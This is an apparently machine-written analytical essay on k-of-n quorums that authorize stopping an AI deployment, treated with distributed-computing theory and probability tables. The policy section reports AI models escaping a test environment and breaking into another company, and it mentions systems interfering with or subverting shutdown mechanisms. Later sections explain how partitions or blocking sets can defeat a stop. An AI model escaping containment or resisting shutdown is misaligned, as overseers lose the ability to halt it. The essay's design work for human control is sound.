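# Safety and liveness tradeoffs in quorums that authorize stopping an AI system

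## Stop quorums and the two ways they fail

A stop quorum is a rule that lets a group of keyholders order an AI deployment to halt once enough of them have signed. A keyholder is any person, organisation or machine whose digital signature counts toward the stop. Similar rules are common where one person acting alone could do too much damage. For example, two officers must turn keys to launch a missile, and many firms require two signatures on a large payment. A stop quorum can fail in two ways, and both can cause harm. A system that halts on an order signed with stolen keys may take down services that people depend on, and a system that keeps running after its overseers want it stopped may be doing the harm the rule is meant to end.

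The theory relevant to stop quorums comes from distributed computing, the branch of computer science that studies how separate machines can act together when some of them fail and messages arrive late. Its theorems show that no stop quorum can both offer maximum resistance to forged orders and guarantee a prompt stop when keyholders fail and the network breaks. Little published work applies these theorems directly to AI stop orders, so claims about stop orders based on results about databases or flight computers are usually applications of textbook material rather than published findings.

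### Keyholders, certificates and enforcement points

Suppose each of n keyholders has a private signing key that nobody else should have. Every machine or site that runs the AI workload has an enforcement point, the component that checks a stop order and halts the workload there. The enforcement point stores a threshold k and the n matching public keys, which can be used to verify signatures but not to produce them.

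To stop a deployment, one keyholder drafts an order that names it, and the keyholders who agree sign the order. Someone gathers the signatures and sends them with the order to every enforcement point. It hardly matters who does this, because altering a signed order invalidates its signatures, although a courier can still lose or delay the order. Each enforcement point counts the valid signatures from different keyholders and halts its workload if there are at least k. An order with enough valid signatures is a stop certificate. A quorum is a set of keyholders whose signatures suffice. Under a k-of-n rule, any k keyholders form a quorum, so a 3-of-5 rule has ten possible quorums of three.

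Real deployments have many possible enforcement points. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers, sorts them into levels, from chips and data centres up to networks and software. At each level it identifies "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner may be a different company from the one that developed the AI. Actions at one level can range from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a data centre. Whoever deployed an AI agent, a program that acts with some autonomy, can also cut off its access to computing power, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). One deployment may therefore have dozens of enforcement points under several owners, and a certificate has to reach all of them.

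The model assumes that every copy of the workload sits behind an enforcement point that can halt it. No quorum can stop a copy running on a machine that nobody has located, whatever the value of k.

### Who may order a stop

The authority to halt AI systems became a political issue in 2026. That summer OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) cites the incident as background to new legislation. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, according to their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order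 a large AI company to shut a system down after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Hall (2026) reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. That same month the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. In November the Governor of California put forward recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have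 a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have left "dangerously unclear" who would use them and on what grounds.

The House bill is a 1-of-1 rule, because an order needs only the Secretary's approval. The Secretary consults two other officials, but neither can block the order. A company may petition for reconsideration, but it must comply in the meantime, and a company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill also prescribes no method for a company to verify that an order came from the Secretary, though regulations could add one. Until they did, a company that received a convincing forgery would have strong reasons to obey it before questioning it.

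A single key can fail in both ways. A thief who copies it can halt the system, and if its holder is asleep, unreachable or dead, nobody can. If several people have keys and any one of them can act (a 1-of-n rule), the system can be halted as long as one holder is available, but a thief has more keys to target. If everyone must sign (n-of-n), a thief would need every key, which is very hard, but any one absent holder can prevent a stop. Most of the interesting rules require more than one signature but fewer than n.

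One reason to raise the threshold is the harm a wrongful halt could do. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions bring more collateral damage, and the House bill would have the Secretary weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. If a hospital or a power grid depends on an AI system, anyone who can order a halt can use it to attack the hospital or the grid. Distrust is another reason, since a developer and a government that would each refuse to give the other sole control of the switch might still accept a rule requiring both to sign.

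By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single large project to build highly general AI, would let technical staff as well as leadership trigger emergency pauses. If either group can trigger a pause alone, this is a 1-of-2 rule, which makes stopping easier but allows more unwarranted stops.

### Forged, blocked and mistaken stops

A forged stop is a halt ordered with stolen or misused keys and without any honest keyholder's agreement. "Honest" here means only that the keyholder follows the rule, guards the key and signs stops that he or she believes are warranted. A keyholder who takes a bribe to sign is dishonest, so a certificate made up entirely of bribed and stolen signatures is forged even though every signature on it is valid. The enforcement point cannot detect the forgery because it only counts valid signatures.

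This definition sets a low bar for the defence. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if a thief has two keys and persuades one honest keyholder to sign, the resulting halt does not count as forged. Resistance to forgery ensures only that at least one honest keyholder looked at the order and agreed. The designer decides whether one is enough, and can require more honest signatures by raising k.

No signature scheme can detect a mistaken stop, because the certificate is valid. Honest keyholders approve the halt themselves but are wrong, perhaps because a faulty sensor produced the alarming log entry or an attacker planted the evidence. Such mistakes are fairly likely. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for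 AI research at Berkeley, makes a related point in Hall's article, which adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Requiring more signatures may filter out some mistakes if the keyholders judge separately and see different evidence, but it adds very little if they all watch the same dashboard.

A blocked stop is a halt that honest keyholders want but cannot bring about because signatures or messages are missing. A keyholder may have lost a key or be on a long flight, a corrupt one may decline to sign, or an intruder may jam the network between the keyholders and the data centre. The AI system itself may also interfere. Under the House bill, the incidents that would justify an order include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down and a system's "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism".

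A stop is blocked if the rule cannot deliver a halt even when every honest keyholder wants one and signs. Disagreement among honest keyholders does not count as a blocked stop. If the rule needs three of five signatures, and two keyholders want a halt but the other three honestly think it unwarranted, the system keeps running and nothing has failed.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have had precise words for these two failures since the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving the correctness of a program with several simultaneous processes requires two essentially different sorts of statement. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". He was generalising from single-process programs, for which one proves that the program never stops with a wrong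 answer and, separately, that it does stop. Lamport has since described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. He later wrote that he "stole" both words from Petri nets, a diagram method for modelling processes, where they mean something else.

Alpern and Schneider made this precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They represent a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property P as the set of acceptable sequences.

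P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that the first i states of σ followed by any continuation β still form a run outside P. In other words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

Neither paper mentions keyholders, but both properties are easy to state for a stop quorum. The safety property is that no enforcement point halts its workload on an order that no honest keyholder agreed to. A violation happens at a definite time on a definite machine. It is "irremediable" in the sense that it stays in the record of the run, even if an operator restarts the system a minute later and no harm results. The liveness property is that whenever all honest keyholders want a halt, the workload eventually halts. Alpern and Schneider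 call statements of this form, in which one event must eventually follow another, leads-to properties. They count as liveness properties provided that the second event is possible.

Given a log of orders and of who truly agreed to them, an auditor can prove a safety failure by pointing to the entry where a forged stop occurred. No finite log can prove that a liveness property has failed, because the halt might still come later. Operators, however, want a halt within a fixed time, such as a minute or an hour. Once the requirement includes a deadline and the state includes a clock, a missed deadline is an identifiable bad event, and the requirement is technically a safety property. Engineers still usually discuss late stops under liveness, because they have the same causes as stops that never come, namely absent signers and delayed messages.

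Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property whatever is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take the smallest safety property that contains P and call it Q. Let L be the set of all runs except those that lie in Q but outside P. The runs common to Q and L are then exactly the runs in P. And L is a liveness property: if some finite stretch had no continuation in L, one could strike all of its continuations from Q and be left with a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of Q. For stop mechanisms this means that any requirement on a single run, however elaborate, comes apart into a prohibition and a promise. (Requirements about averages over many runs, such as a 99% success rate, fall outside the scheme.)

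Safety and liveness are each trivial to guarantee alone, and the difficulty is in guaranteeing both. An enforcement point that ignores every order will never obey a forged one, so it has perfect safety in the technical sense. One that halts its workload as soon as it powers up will never fail to carry out a wanted stop, so it has perfect liveness.

The word "safety" can mislead readers who come from AI policy. In ordinary speech, "AI safety" means keeping AI systems from doing harm, and people want a kill switch because they fear a system that will not stop. In the technical vocabulary, a failure to stop is a liveness failure, while safety means that no false stop occurs. An engineer who reports that a shutdown protocol "preserves safety under all conditions" may therefore be describing a protocol that leaves a dangerous system running under some of those conditions.

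Specialists in nuclear command call the same pair of demands the always/never problem. A nuclear weapon should always work when the legitimate authority orders its use, and it should never work otherwise. Locks, codes and the two-person rule help prevent unauthorized use, but each adds a way for a legitimate order to fail. With a weapon, the main danger is unauthorized use, which argues for accepting some risk that a legitimate order will fail. The stakes are often reversed for an order to stop an AI system. In many deployments, a few hours of unwanted running could do lasting damage, while a few hours of unwarranted downtime would be a nuisance. That ranking may not hold where lives depend on the service.

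### Faults and timing

How much a stop rule can guarantee depends on what may go wrong, and the theory makes its assumptions about this explicit, including how participants may fail. In a crash fault, a participant stops working and does nothing more. A keyholder whose signing device has died has crashed in this sense, and a keyholder who can't be reached is equivalent for the purposes of a stop. A Byzantine fault is more severe because the participant may behave arbitrarily, which includes lying, signing falsely or staying silent. The name comes from an allegory about generals besieging a city, some of them traitors, but the fault can occur without malice, as when broken hardware sends different readings to different neighbours.

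The distinction affects how faulty keyholders are counted. A crashed keyholder can only help to block a stop. A Byzantine keyholder can sign a forged order and also withhold its signature from a genuine one, so a cautious designer has to allow for both. Enforcement points can fail as well. A crashed one may leave its workload running with nobody able to reach it, and a Byzantine one may falsely report that it has halted the workload.

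Other assumptions concern timing. Theorists use three network models, which differ in practice in how much a participant can infer when another doesn't respond.

| Timing model | Assumption | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Every message arrives within a known time | Once that time has passed, a sender that should have sent a message has failed |
| Partially synchronous | Delays become bounded after some moment that nobody knows in advance | Nothing certain at any given moment, though a patient receiver will eventually hear from every working sender |
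| Asynchronous | No upper bound on how long a message may take | Nothing: a slow sender and a dead one look the same |

The synchronous model is the easiest to design for, but its timing assumption is also the easiest to violate. For a stop quorum, the known time limit must include the time to wake people, show them the evidence and persuade them, as well as network delay. How long real shutdown procedures take is an empirical question. A network partition, which leaves groups of participants unable to reach each other, also violates the assumption for as long as it lasts. Partitions can happen by accident, but an adversary who wants to block a stop also has reason to cause one. A guarantee that depends on a working network is therefore least reliable in the emergency it is meant for.

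### Three separate limits

Three arguments support the claim that no stop quorum can guarantee both safety and liveness. Writers often conflate them, although they rest on different assumptions and lead to different remedies.

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker with k stolen keys can forge a stop. Silencing a blocking set, a group of keyholders with at least one member in every quorum, is enough to block a stop. The smallest blocking set has n − k + 1 members. Because k and n − k + 1 always add up to n + 1, raising k by one means that forgery takes one more key and blocking takes one fewer absence. This tradeoff follows from counting alone, so faster messages and better cryptography do not change it.

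No choice of k solves the problem of lost contact, which arises even with one keyholder, one machine and no dishonesty. If the cable between them breaks and the machine keeps running, a later stop order will not reach it. If the machine instead halts whenever it hears nothing, anyone who can cut the cable can halt it without stealing a key. In Hall's article, Nitzberg suggests the second approach, with chips that run only while a message arrives every minute "from the authorities". This is a form of lease, a permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it.

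The agreement argument concerns participants who must all settle on one outcome, such as whether a stop order or a rival restart order takes effect first. A theorem rules out any guarantee that they will agree in an asynchronous network if even one of them may crash. This is the most often cited of the three results and the easiest to misapply. A plain stop works as a latch, which can change from running to stopped but cannot change back by itself. Each enforcement point can act on a valid certificate as soon as it arrives, whatever the others have received, so the theorem does not apply to a plain stop. It becomes relevant when a design must also handle restarts, revocations or a halt that must take effect everywhere or nowhere.

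## How many signatures to require

Even if every message arrives promptly, k limits how many corrupted and how many silent keyholders a stop quorum can withstand.

### The sum rule

Since forging a stop takes k keys, a k-of-n rule withstands up to k − 1 corrupted keyholders. Since a genuine stop needs k signatures, the rule also withstands up to n − k silent ones. The two limits add up to

(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1.

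If stopping the system requires k of n signatures, the quorum can tolerate k − 1 corrupted keyholders without allowing a forged stop order, and n − k silent keyholders without blocking a real one. These tolerances always add up to n − 1, so k only determines how that total is divided. A 1-of-n rule tolerates n − 1 silent keyholders but no corrupted ones, and an n-of-n rule does the reverse.

The same limits apply to money guarded by several keys. According to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), a wallet that requires m of n keys survives the loss of up to n − m keys and the leak of up to m − 1. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives matching figures for digital signatures, but says a k-of-n scheme can "ideally" tolerate n − k unavailable participants, and some schemes tolerate fewer.

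Whether a stop quorum reaches the ideal depends on how its keyholders sign. If each has a separate key, the enforcement point can discard an invalid signature and count the rest, so a saboteur gains nothing by sending an invalid signature instead of staying silent. Other schemes split one key into shares, and the shareholders combine their partial results into a single signature. In NIST's simplest example, all three shareholders must contribute, and one wrong contribution makes the combined signature invalid.

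Current standards work puts secrecy ahead of availability. NIST issued its first call for multi-party threshold schemes in January 2026. A forum post from the drafting stage, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, explains that submitters must prove their schemes secure against active attackers for critical properties such as the secrecy of the key, but may leave out some others, such as availability. A scheme may abort without producing a signature when a participant misbehaves. Many uses can tolerate this because the parties can try again later. But an abort may block a stop order, so anyone building a stop quorum on such a scheme has to check separately that k honest keyholders can always finish.

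### Meeting both demands

Designers often start from the faults they want to withstand and work back to n and k. Suppose a rule must resist b corrupted keyholders who try to forge a stop, and must also work when w keyholders are silent. Resisting the forgers requires k ≥ b + 1. Working without the silent keyholders requires k ≤ n − w. Some value of k satisfies both conditions exactly when b + 1 ≤ n − w, or

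n ≥ b + w + 1.

To withstand one forger and three silent keyholders, for example, a designer needs at least five keyholders. With five, k must be 2, and with six, k can be 2 or 3.

If the same f keyholders might forge a stop or withhold their signatures from a genuine one, b and w both equal f, and the condition becomes n ≥ 2f + 1. The smallest rules that meet it are 2-of-3 for one corrupted keyholder, 3-of-5 for two and 4-of-7 for three. If b keyholders are corrupted and c honest ones may be unreachable, up to b + c may fail to sign at once, so the condition is n ≥ 2b + c + 1. With one corrupted keyholder and three unreachable ones, the smallest rule is therefore 2-of-6.

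A plain stop needs 2f + 1, rather than the 3f + 1 that readers who know consensus protocols may expect. The larger number applies to systems in which two valid orders can conflict, such as a stop and a restart.

### Rules that do more than count

Some rules depend on who has signed as well as how many. NIST gives the example of a signature that is valid only if one member from each of three groups with different roles takes part. A stop rule could likewise require one signature from the developer, one from a government and one from an outside auditor, with two keyholders in each group.

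No such rule escapes the tradeoff, as long as extra signatures never hurt, meaning that if one set of signatures suffices, any larger set that includes it suffices too. Mathematicians call a rule like this monotone. Take any monotone rule and any coalition C of keyholders. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- C can issue a stop without help.
- The keyholders outside C can block every stop.

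The proof uses only the fact that a blocking set has a member in every quorum. If C contains a quorum, the outsiders have no member in that quorum and cannot block it, so the two statements are never both true. If C contains no quorum, every quorum includes someone outside C. The outsiders are then a blocking set, so at least one of the statements is always true.

Edmonds and Fulkerson (1970), in *Bottleneck Extrema*, proved a more general form of this while studying optimization problems, such as assigning workers to a production line so that its slowest step is as fast as possible. They also showed that listing the smallest blocking sets, then finding the smallest sets that share a member with each of them, gives back the original list of smallest quorums. The groups that can block a stop therefore determine which groups can order one.

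Under the three-group rule, the government and the auditor cannot stop the system without the developer, so the developer's two keyholders, acting together, can block any stop. When parties negotiate over a stop rule, a developer may call this protection against arbitrary shutdown, and a regulator may call it a veto. Both are describing the same rule, so no wording of it can give the developer the protection without the veto.

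A blocking set can also use its veto selectively. *The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) studies blocking sets in networks such as Stellar, a payment system whose participants choose whose agreement they require. In such a network, a blocking set can refuse only the transactions that involve particular accounts. In a stop quorum shared by several developers, a blocking set could sign every order against a competitor's system and refuse any order against its own members' systems, so its record would look cooperative until someone tried to stop a member's system.

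The dichotomy also extends the sum rule to every monotone rule. Let s be the number of keyholders in the smallest quorum. Any s − 1 keyholders are too few to contain a quorum, so the remaining n − s + 1 can block. The rule therefore withstands s − 1 corrupted keyholders and at most n − s silent ones, for a total of at most n − 1. Every k-of-n rule reaches that maximum, but more elaborate rules often fall short. Florian and colleagues give an example with five members, numbered 0 to 4, whose smallest quorums are {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3, 4}. Under a stop rule with those quorums, forging a stop would take three keys, as it does under 3-of-5, but member 0 could block every stop alone. The three-group rule with six keyholders withstands two corrupted keyholders and one silent one, for a total of three, whereas a 3-of-6 or 4-of-6 rule would withstand a total of five.

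That comparison assumes that all keyholders are equally likely to fail. A designer might still choose the three-group rule because one intruder could compromise all the keys in an organisation, or because no party would accept a rule that left it out.

### Five keyholders with realistic faults

Counting faults doesn't measure how likely they are. NIST cautions that a property that fails after fewer compromises is not necessarily easier to break, because the compromises may be of different kinds. For example, a key's owner is usually more likely to be unreachable on a plane than to have the key stolen from a secure device.

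Suppose there are five keyholders. Each has a 1% chance that a thief has compromised the key and a 5% chance of being unreachable when a stop is needed. Assume also that these faults are independent, and that a single thief holds all the compromised keys and uses them whenever there are enough. A forged stop is then possible if at least k keys are compromised:

F(k) = the sum, from j = k to 5, of C(5, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(5−j),

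where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j keyholders out of five. A wanted stop is blocked if at least 6 − k keyholders are unreachable:

B(k) = the sum, from j = 6 − k to 5, of C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j).

For k = 3, the probability of forgery is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵, or about one in 100,000. The same calculation for each threshold gives the following results.

| Threshold k | Corrupted keyholders withstood | Silent keyholders withstood | Chance that a thief can forge a stop | Chance that a wanted stop is blocked |
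|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.098% | 0.0030% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.00099% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.0000050% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

A single keyholder would be exposed to forgery 1% of the time and unreachable 5% of the time. Letting any one of five keyholders stop the system raises the risk of forgery to 4.9%, and requiring all five raises the chance that a needed keyholder is unreachable to 22.6%. Requiring two, three or four signatures is better than relying on a single keyholder on both measures.

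A 3-of-5 rule tolerates up to two absent signers and up to two stolen keys, but a blocked stop is still more than 100 times as likely as a forged one. Absence is five times as common as theft, and each failure requires three faults at once, so the fivefold difference is roughly cubed.

An attacker who compromises a key may or may not leave its owner with a copy. In a study of how to combine the keys that protect digital money, *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) distinguished four states of a key. A key is safe if only its owner has it, lost if nobody has it, leaked if both the owner and an attacker have it, and stolen if only the attacker has it. Schneier (2022) observed in *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the idea applies well beyond wallets. The table treats compromised keys as leaked, so their owners can still sign a genuine stop. If the keys are stolen instead, their owners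 cannot sign. Adding this 1% of signers to the 5% who are unreachable raises the chance of a blocked stop under 3-of-5 from 0.12% to 0.20%, with no change in the chance of a forgery.

These figures depend most on the assumption of independence, which is also the least realistic assumption because a single event can disable or expose several keys at once.

### Choosing k by expected loss

The table cannot identify the best threshold without some view of what each failure would cost. Let α be the probability that a stop is warranted in a given month, H the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed stop. The expected loss in a month is

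L(k) = (1 − α) × H × F(k) + α × M × B(k),

and the best k is the one that makes L(k) smallest. Costs here include harm to people and anything else the designer cares about, expressed in money for convenience.

Suppose a stop is warranted in one month out of a hundred. The next table compares three cases with invented costs. In the base case, a false halt costs $10 million and a missed stop costs $1 billion. The second case raises the cost of a false halt to $1 billion, which might be right for a system that hospitals depend on. The third keeps the cost of a false halt at $10 million and raises the cost of a missed stop to $100 billion.

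| Threshold k | Base case | Costlier false halt | Costlier missed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $485,000 | $48.5 million | $486,000 |
| 2 | **$10,000** | $971,000 | **$39,700** |
| 3 | $11,700 | **$21,300** | $1.16 million |
| 4 | $226,000 | $226,000 | $22.6 million |
| 5 | $2.26 million | $2.26 million | $226 million |

In the base case, a threshold of 2 is slightly better than 3. Making false halts a hundred times as costly changes the best threshold to 3. Making missed stops a hundred times as costly leaves it at 2, but raises the extra cost of choosing 3 from under $2,000 a month to more than $1 million a month.

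Treating each signature as evidence that a stop is warranted helps explain why. In this model, each keyholder is reachable with probability 0.95 and, if reachable, signs whenever a stop is warranted. When no stop is warranted, a key signs only if a thief has it, which has probability 0.01. A signature is therefore 95 times as likely when a stop is warranted as when it is not, and a missing signature is about 20 times less likely. With exactly one signature out of five, the combined ratio is about 1/1,600. With two, it is 95² × (0.05/0.99)³, or about 1.16, so that outcome is almost equally likely whether or not a stop is warranted. The ratio is about 2,190 with three signatures and 4.1 million with four.

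These ratios are the points at which the best threshold changes. Define β as (1 − α)H/(αM), the cost of a false halt relative to that of a missed stop, weighted by how often each could arise. One signature should be enough if β is below about 1/1,600. The best threshold is two signatures from there up to 1.16, three up to 2,190, four up to 4.1 million, and all five above that. With the base-case figures for everything else, β is below 1/1,600 only if a missed stop costs more than $1.6 trillion. People who think an uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe may consider that realistic, and for them the model supports letting any one keyholder stop the system.

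Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the problem for any number of identical, independent components with two kinds of failure. Sah had in mind relay circuits, safety monitors and committees that must accept good projects and reject bad ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a keyholder fails to sign a warranted stop and q₂ the probability that a key signs an unwarranted one. Set t = (1 − q₁)/q₂ and r = q₁/(1 − q₂). As long as a keyholder is more likely to sign a warranted stop than an unwarranted one, the best threshold is the smallest whole number that is at least

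K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r),

unless the stakes are so lopsided that K falls outside the range from 0 to n. For the three cases in the table, K is 1.98, 2.59 and 1.37, which round up to 2, 3 and 2. A threshold of 0 is the best choice if β is small enough (below about one in three million in this example), and it corresponds to a system that is permanently halted. If a missed stop would be that bad, the designer shouldn't run the system at all.

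Away from the boundaries, the best threshold is not very sensitive to the costs. β must change by a factor of 1,881 to move it by a full step, so a designer who can only guess the costs to within a factor of ten will often still find the best threshold. The fault probabilities can matter more. If keyholders are unreachable 20% of the time, perhaps at night or over a holiday, a 3-of-5 rule fails to deliver a wanted stop 5.8% of the time. A third signature is then worth requiring only if β exceeds 53, compared with 1.16 before. If instead 5% of keys are compromised and 1% of keyholders are unreachable, the reverse of the original probabilities, the best threshold at equal stakes rises from 2 to 4.

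Organisations that refuse to put a price on a catastrophe, or cannot agree on one, can instead set a maximum probability for each kind of failure. *Towards a General Theory of Consensus* (Fan, 2025) proposes a similar approach for networks of unreliable machines. Its "reliability quorum" is the smallest threshold that achieves a target probability of success, rather than one derived from a fixed number of faults. For a stop quorum, an organisation might require each failure to have a probability below one in 10,000. With five keyholders, no threshold meets that requirement, because 2-of-5 is too easy to forge and 3-of-5 is too easy to block. The organisation would have to relax a target, make its keyholders more reliable or recruit more of them.

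### Adding keyholders

Each new keyholder adds one to the total tolerance, which is n − 1, so a large enough group can withstand any fixed number of forgers and absentees. However, recruiting more keyholders does not remove the tradeoff. The following figures are for slightly larger groups with the same fault probabilities as before.

| Rule | Chance that a thief can forge a stop | Chance that a wanted stop is blocked |
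|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.00099% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.0020% | 0.0086% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.000015% | 0.22% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.000034% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000002% | 0.38% |

Adding a sixth keyholder meets the target of one in 10,000 if the threshold stays at 3. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 makes forgery about 29 times less likely and blocking about 6 times less likely.

The tradeoff remains within each group size, however. With six keyholders, the choice is between 3-of-6 and 4-of-6, and 4-of-6 makes forgery over 100 times less likely but a blocked stop about 26 times as likely. With seven, going from 4 to 5 signatures makes a blocked stop nearly 20 times as likely. Adding one keyholder never improves the worst-case tolerance of both faults at once. If k stays the same, the group can tolerate one more absence, but a thief has more keys to try, so the chance of forgery doubles between 3-of-5 and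 3-of-6. If k also rises by one, the group can tolerate one more stolen key but no more absences.

Sah also worked out how the best threshold, K, grows with the number of keyholders. In the running example, each additional keyholder raises K by about 0.40, so five new keyholders justify roughly two more required signatures. For a large group, the best threshold is therefore around 40% of the keyholders. It is below half because silence is more common than compromise in this example, and it would be above half if compromise were more common.

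Additional keyholders help less when an attacker can steal the only copy of a key, because each theft both takes a key from the owner and gives it to the attacker. Eyal counted a wallet as failed if its owner couldn't use it or an attacker could, treated the two failures as equally bad, and searched for the best way to combine a given number of keys. When theft was the only fault, going from an odd number of keys to the next even number brought no improvement. If the chances of loss and leakage differ by less than the chance of theft, the best design for a wallet with two equally reliable keys uses only one of them.

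With four keys and a small chance of theft, the best wallet often gave one key more weight than the others. It accepted that key together with any other, or the remaining three together, which is equivalent to a 3-of-5 rule in which one person has two votes. If a thief steals any two keys, the thief can forge a signature under 2-of-4, and the owners can no longer sign under 3-of-4. Under the weighted rule, the theft of two keys does damage only if it includes the key with two votes, which is true of three of the six possible pairs. Giving every key one vote is therefore not always best, even when the keyholders are equally reliable. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, which covers juries as well as relay circuits, gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is optimal.

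The larger practical difficulty is finding more people as careful as the first five. Eyal notes that adding keys may mean giving them to less trusted individuals, and collecting more signatures also takes longer. Suppose an organisation expands from five keyholders to seven and relaxes its standards for all of them, raising the chance of compromise from 1% to 3% per key. A 4-of-7 rule then has a 0.0026% chance of forgery, more than twice that of the original 3-of-5 rule, even though the thief needs an extra key.

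## What a machine should do when it loses contact

Changing n or k does not help when messages cannot reach the machine. Suppose the link between the keyholders and an enforcement point breaks at noon, and consider two cases. In the first, nobody orders a stop that afternoon. In the second, all n keyholders sign a stop order at one o'clock, but the certificate never arrives.

An enforcement point that has lost contact receives no messages, whether or not the workload needs to be stopped. A program with fixed rules behaves identically when its inputs are identical, so it either halts the workload in both cases or keeps it running in both, and either choice is wrong in one of them. Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument, and many impossibility results in distributed computing depend on one.

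The number of keyholders makes no difference if their signatures can't reach the machine, but their location can matter. If at least k of them are on the machine's side of the break, they can still complete a certificate and deliver it. Placing k keyholders beside every machine would guarantee this, but then anyone who took over the site could also control the stop.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the enforcement point halts by two o'clock with probability p if it has received nothing. Since p is the same on both afternoons, the chance of wrongly halting on the quiet one is p and the chance of wrongly running on the urgent one is 1 − p, so reducing either chance raises the other by the same amount.

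The argument assumes that the enforcement point has no other evidence. A sensor on the machine might detect that the workload is misbehaving, but it cannot detect what the keyholders have decided. A machine that halts because of its sensor is applying a separate rule with its own false alarms, rather than carrying out an order.

### The CAP theorem

The best-known result of this kind is the CAP theorem for databases, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no web service can guarantee all three at once, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of the conjecture. Their *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* states the theorem for a register, a single stored value that clients can read or overwrite through any of several servers. The register is atomic if it behaves as though one central server handled every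 request in turn. If the network can lose messages, no service can provide an atomic register and also guarantee a response to every request.

Their proof sketch puts one server, p₁, on one side of a partition and all the others on the other side. A client asks p₂, one of the others, for the current value. A client may already have written v₁ at p₁ and received a confirmation, or the value written may have been v₂. No message from p₁ reaches p₂, so p₂ cannot distinguish the two cases however long it waits. It must either give an answer that may be wrong or never answer.

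A stop flag is a register that starts at "running" and can change once, to "stopped", when the keyholders issue a certificate. Whenever the workload does a piece of work, it in effect reads the flag as "running". During a partition, a machine can stay available by continuing to work, but it may be acting on an out-of-date value. Halting until contact returns removes that risk but leaves users without the service.

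The CAP theorem applies to a stop flag, even though the flag never has to reconcile competing writes and is therefore simpler than a general register. The original proof, in Gilbert and Lynch's *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, uses only one write on one side of the partition and one later read on the other, and a stop flag allows both.

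Unlike a database server, which can keep a client waiting, an enforcement point cannot postpone its decision, because the workload is either running or halted while it waits. The safety and liveness labels also switch. Gilbert and Lynch class consistency as a safety property and availability as a liveness property, but for a stop quorum, acting on an out-of-date "running" status is a liveness failure.

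A clock can show an enforcement point that it has lost contact, but not whether anyone has ordered a stop since. Clocks have a similar limit in distributed services. The original paper shows that in an asynchronous network, a service that always responds must sometimes give wrong answers even when no message is lost, because a server cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch then gave every server a clock running at the same rate and assumed that each message either arrives within a known time or is lost. (They called this model partially synchronous, though that term usually refers to different assumptions.) A service that always responds must still sometimes give wrong answers when messages are lost. However, a server that has waited long enough for a reply can now conclude that a message is missing, so the service can avoid wrong answers when no message is lost.

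Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objected that the theorem's definitions fit real systems badly. Several of the objections matter for stop orders:

- Availability has no time limit, so a response after a week counts. If every partition eventually ends, a server can simply wait for the end and then answer correctly. The theorem therefore holds only if a partition may last forever.
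- Only servers that have not failed must respond. An algorithm that crashes every server it cuts off would technically count as available.
- The proof assumes that the write finishes before the read begins. An algorithm could instead delay confirming the write, and then the old value would be a legitimate answer.

Kleppmann repaired the theorem by assuming that servers never crash and that links may lose messages forever, but he doubted that even the repaired version had much practical use.

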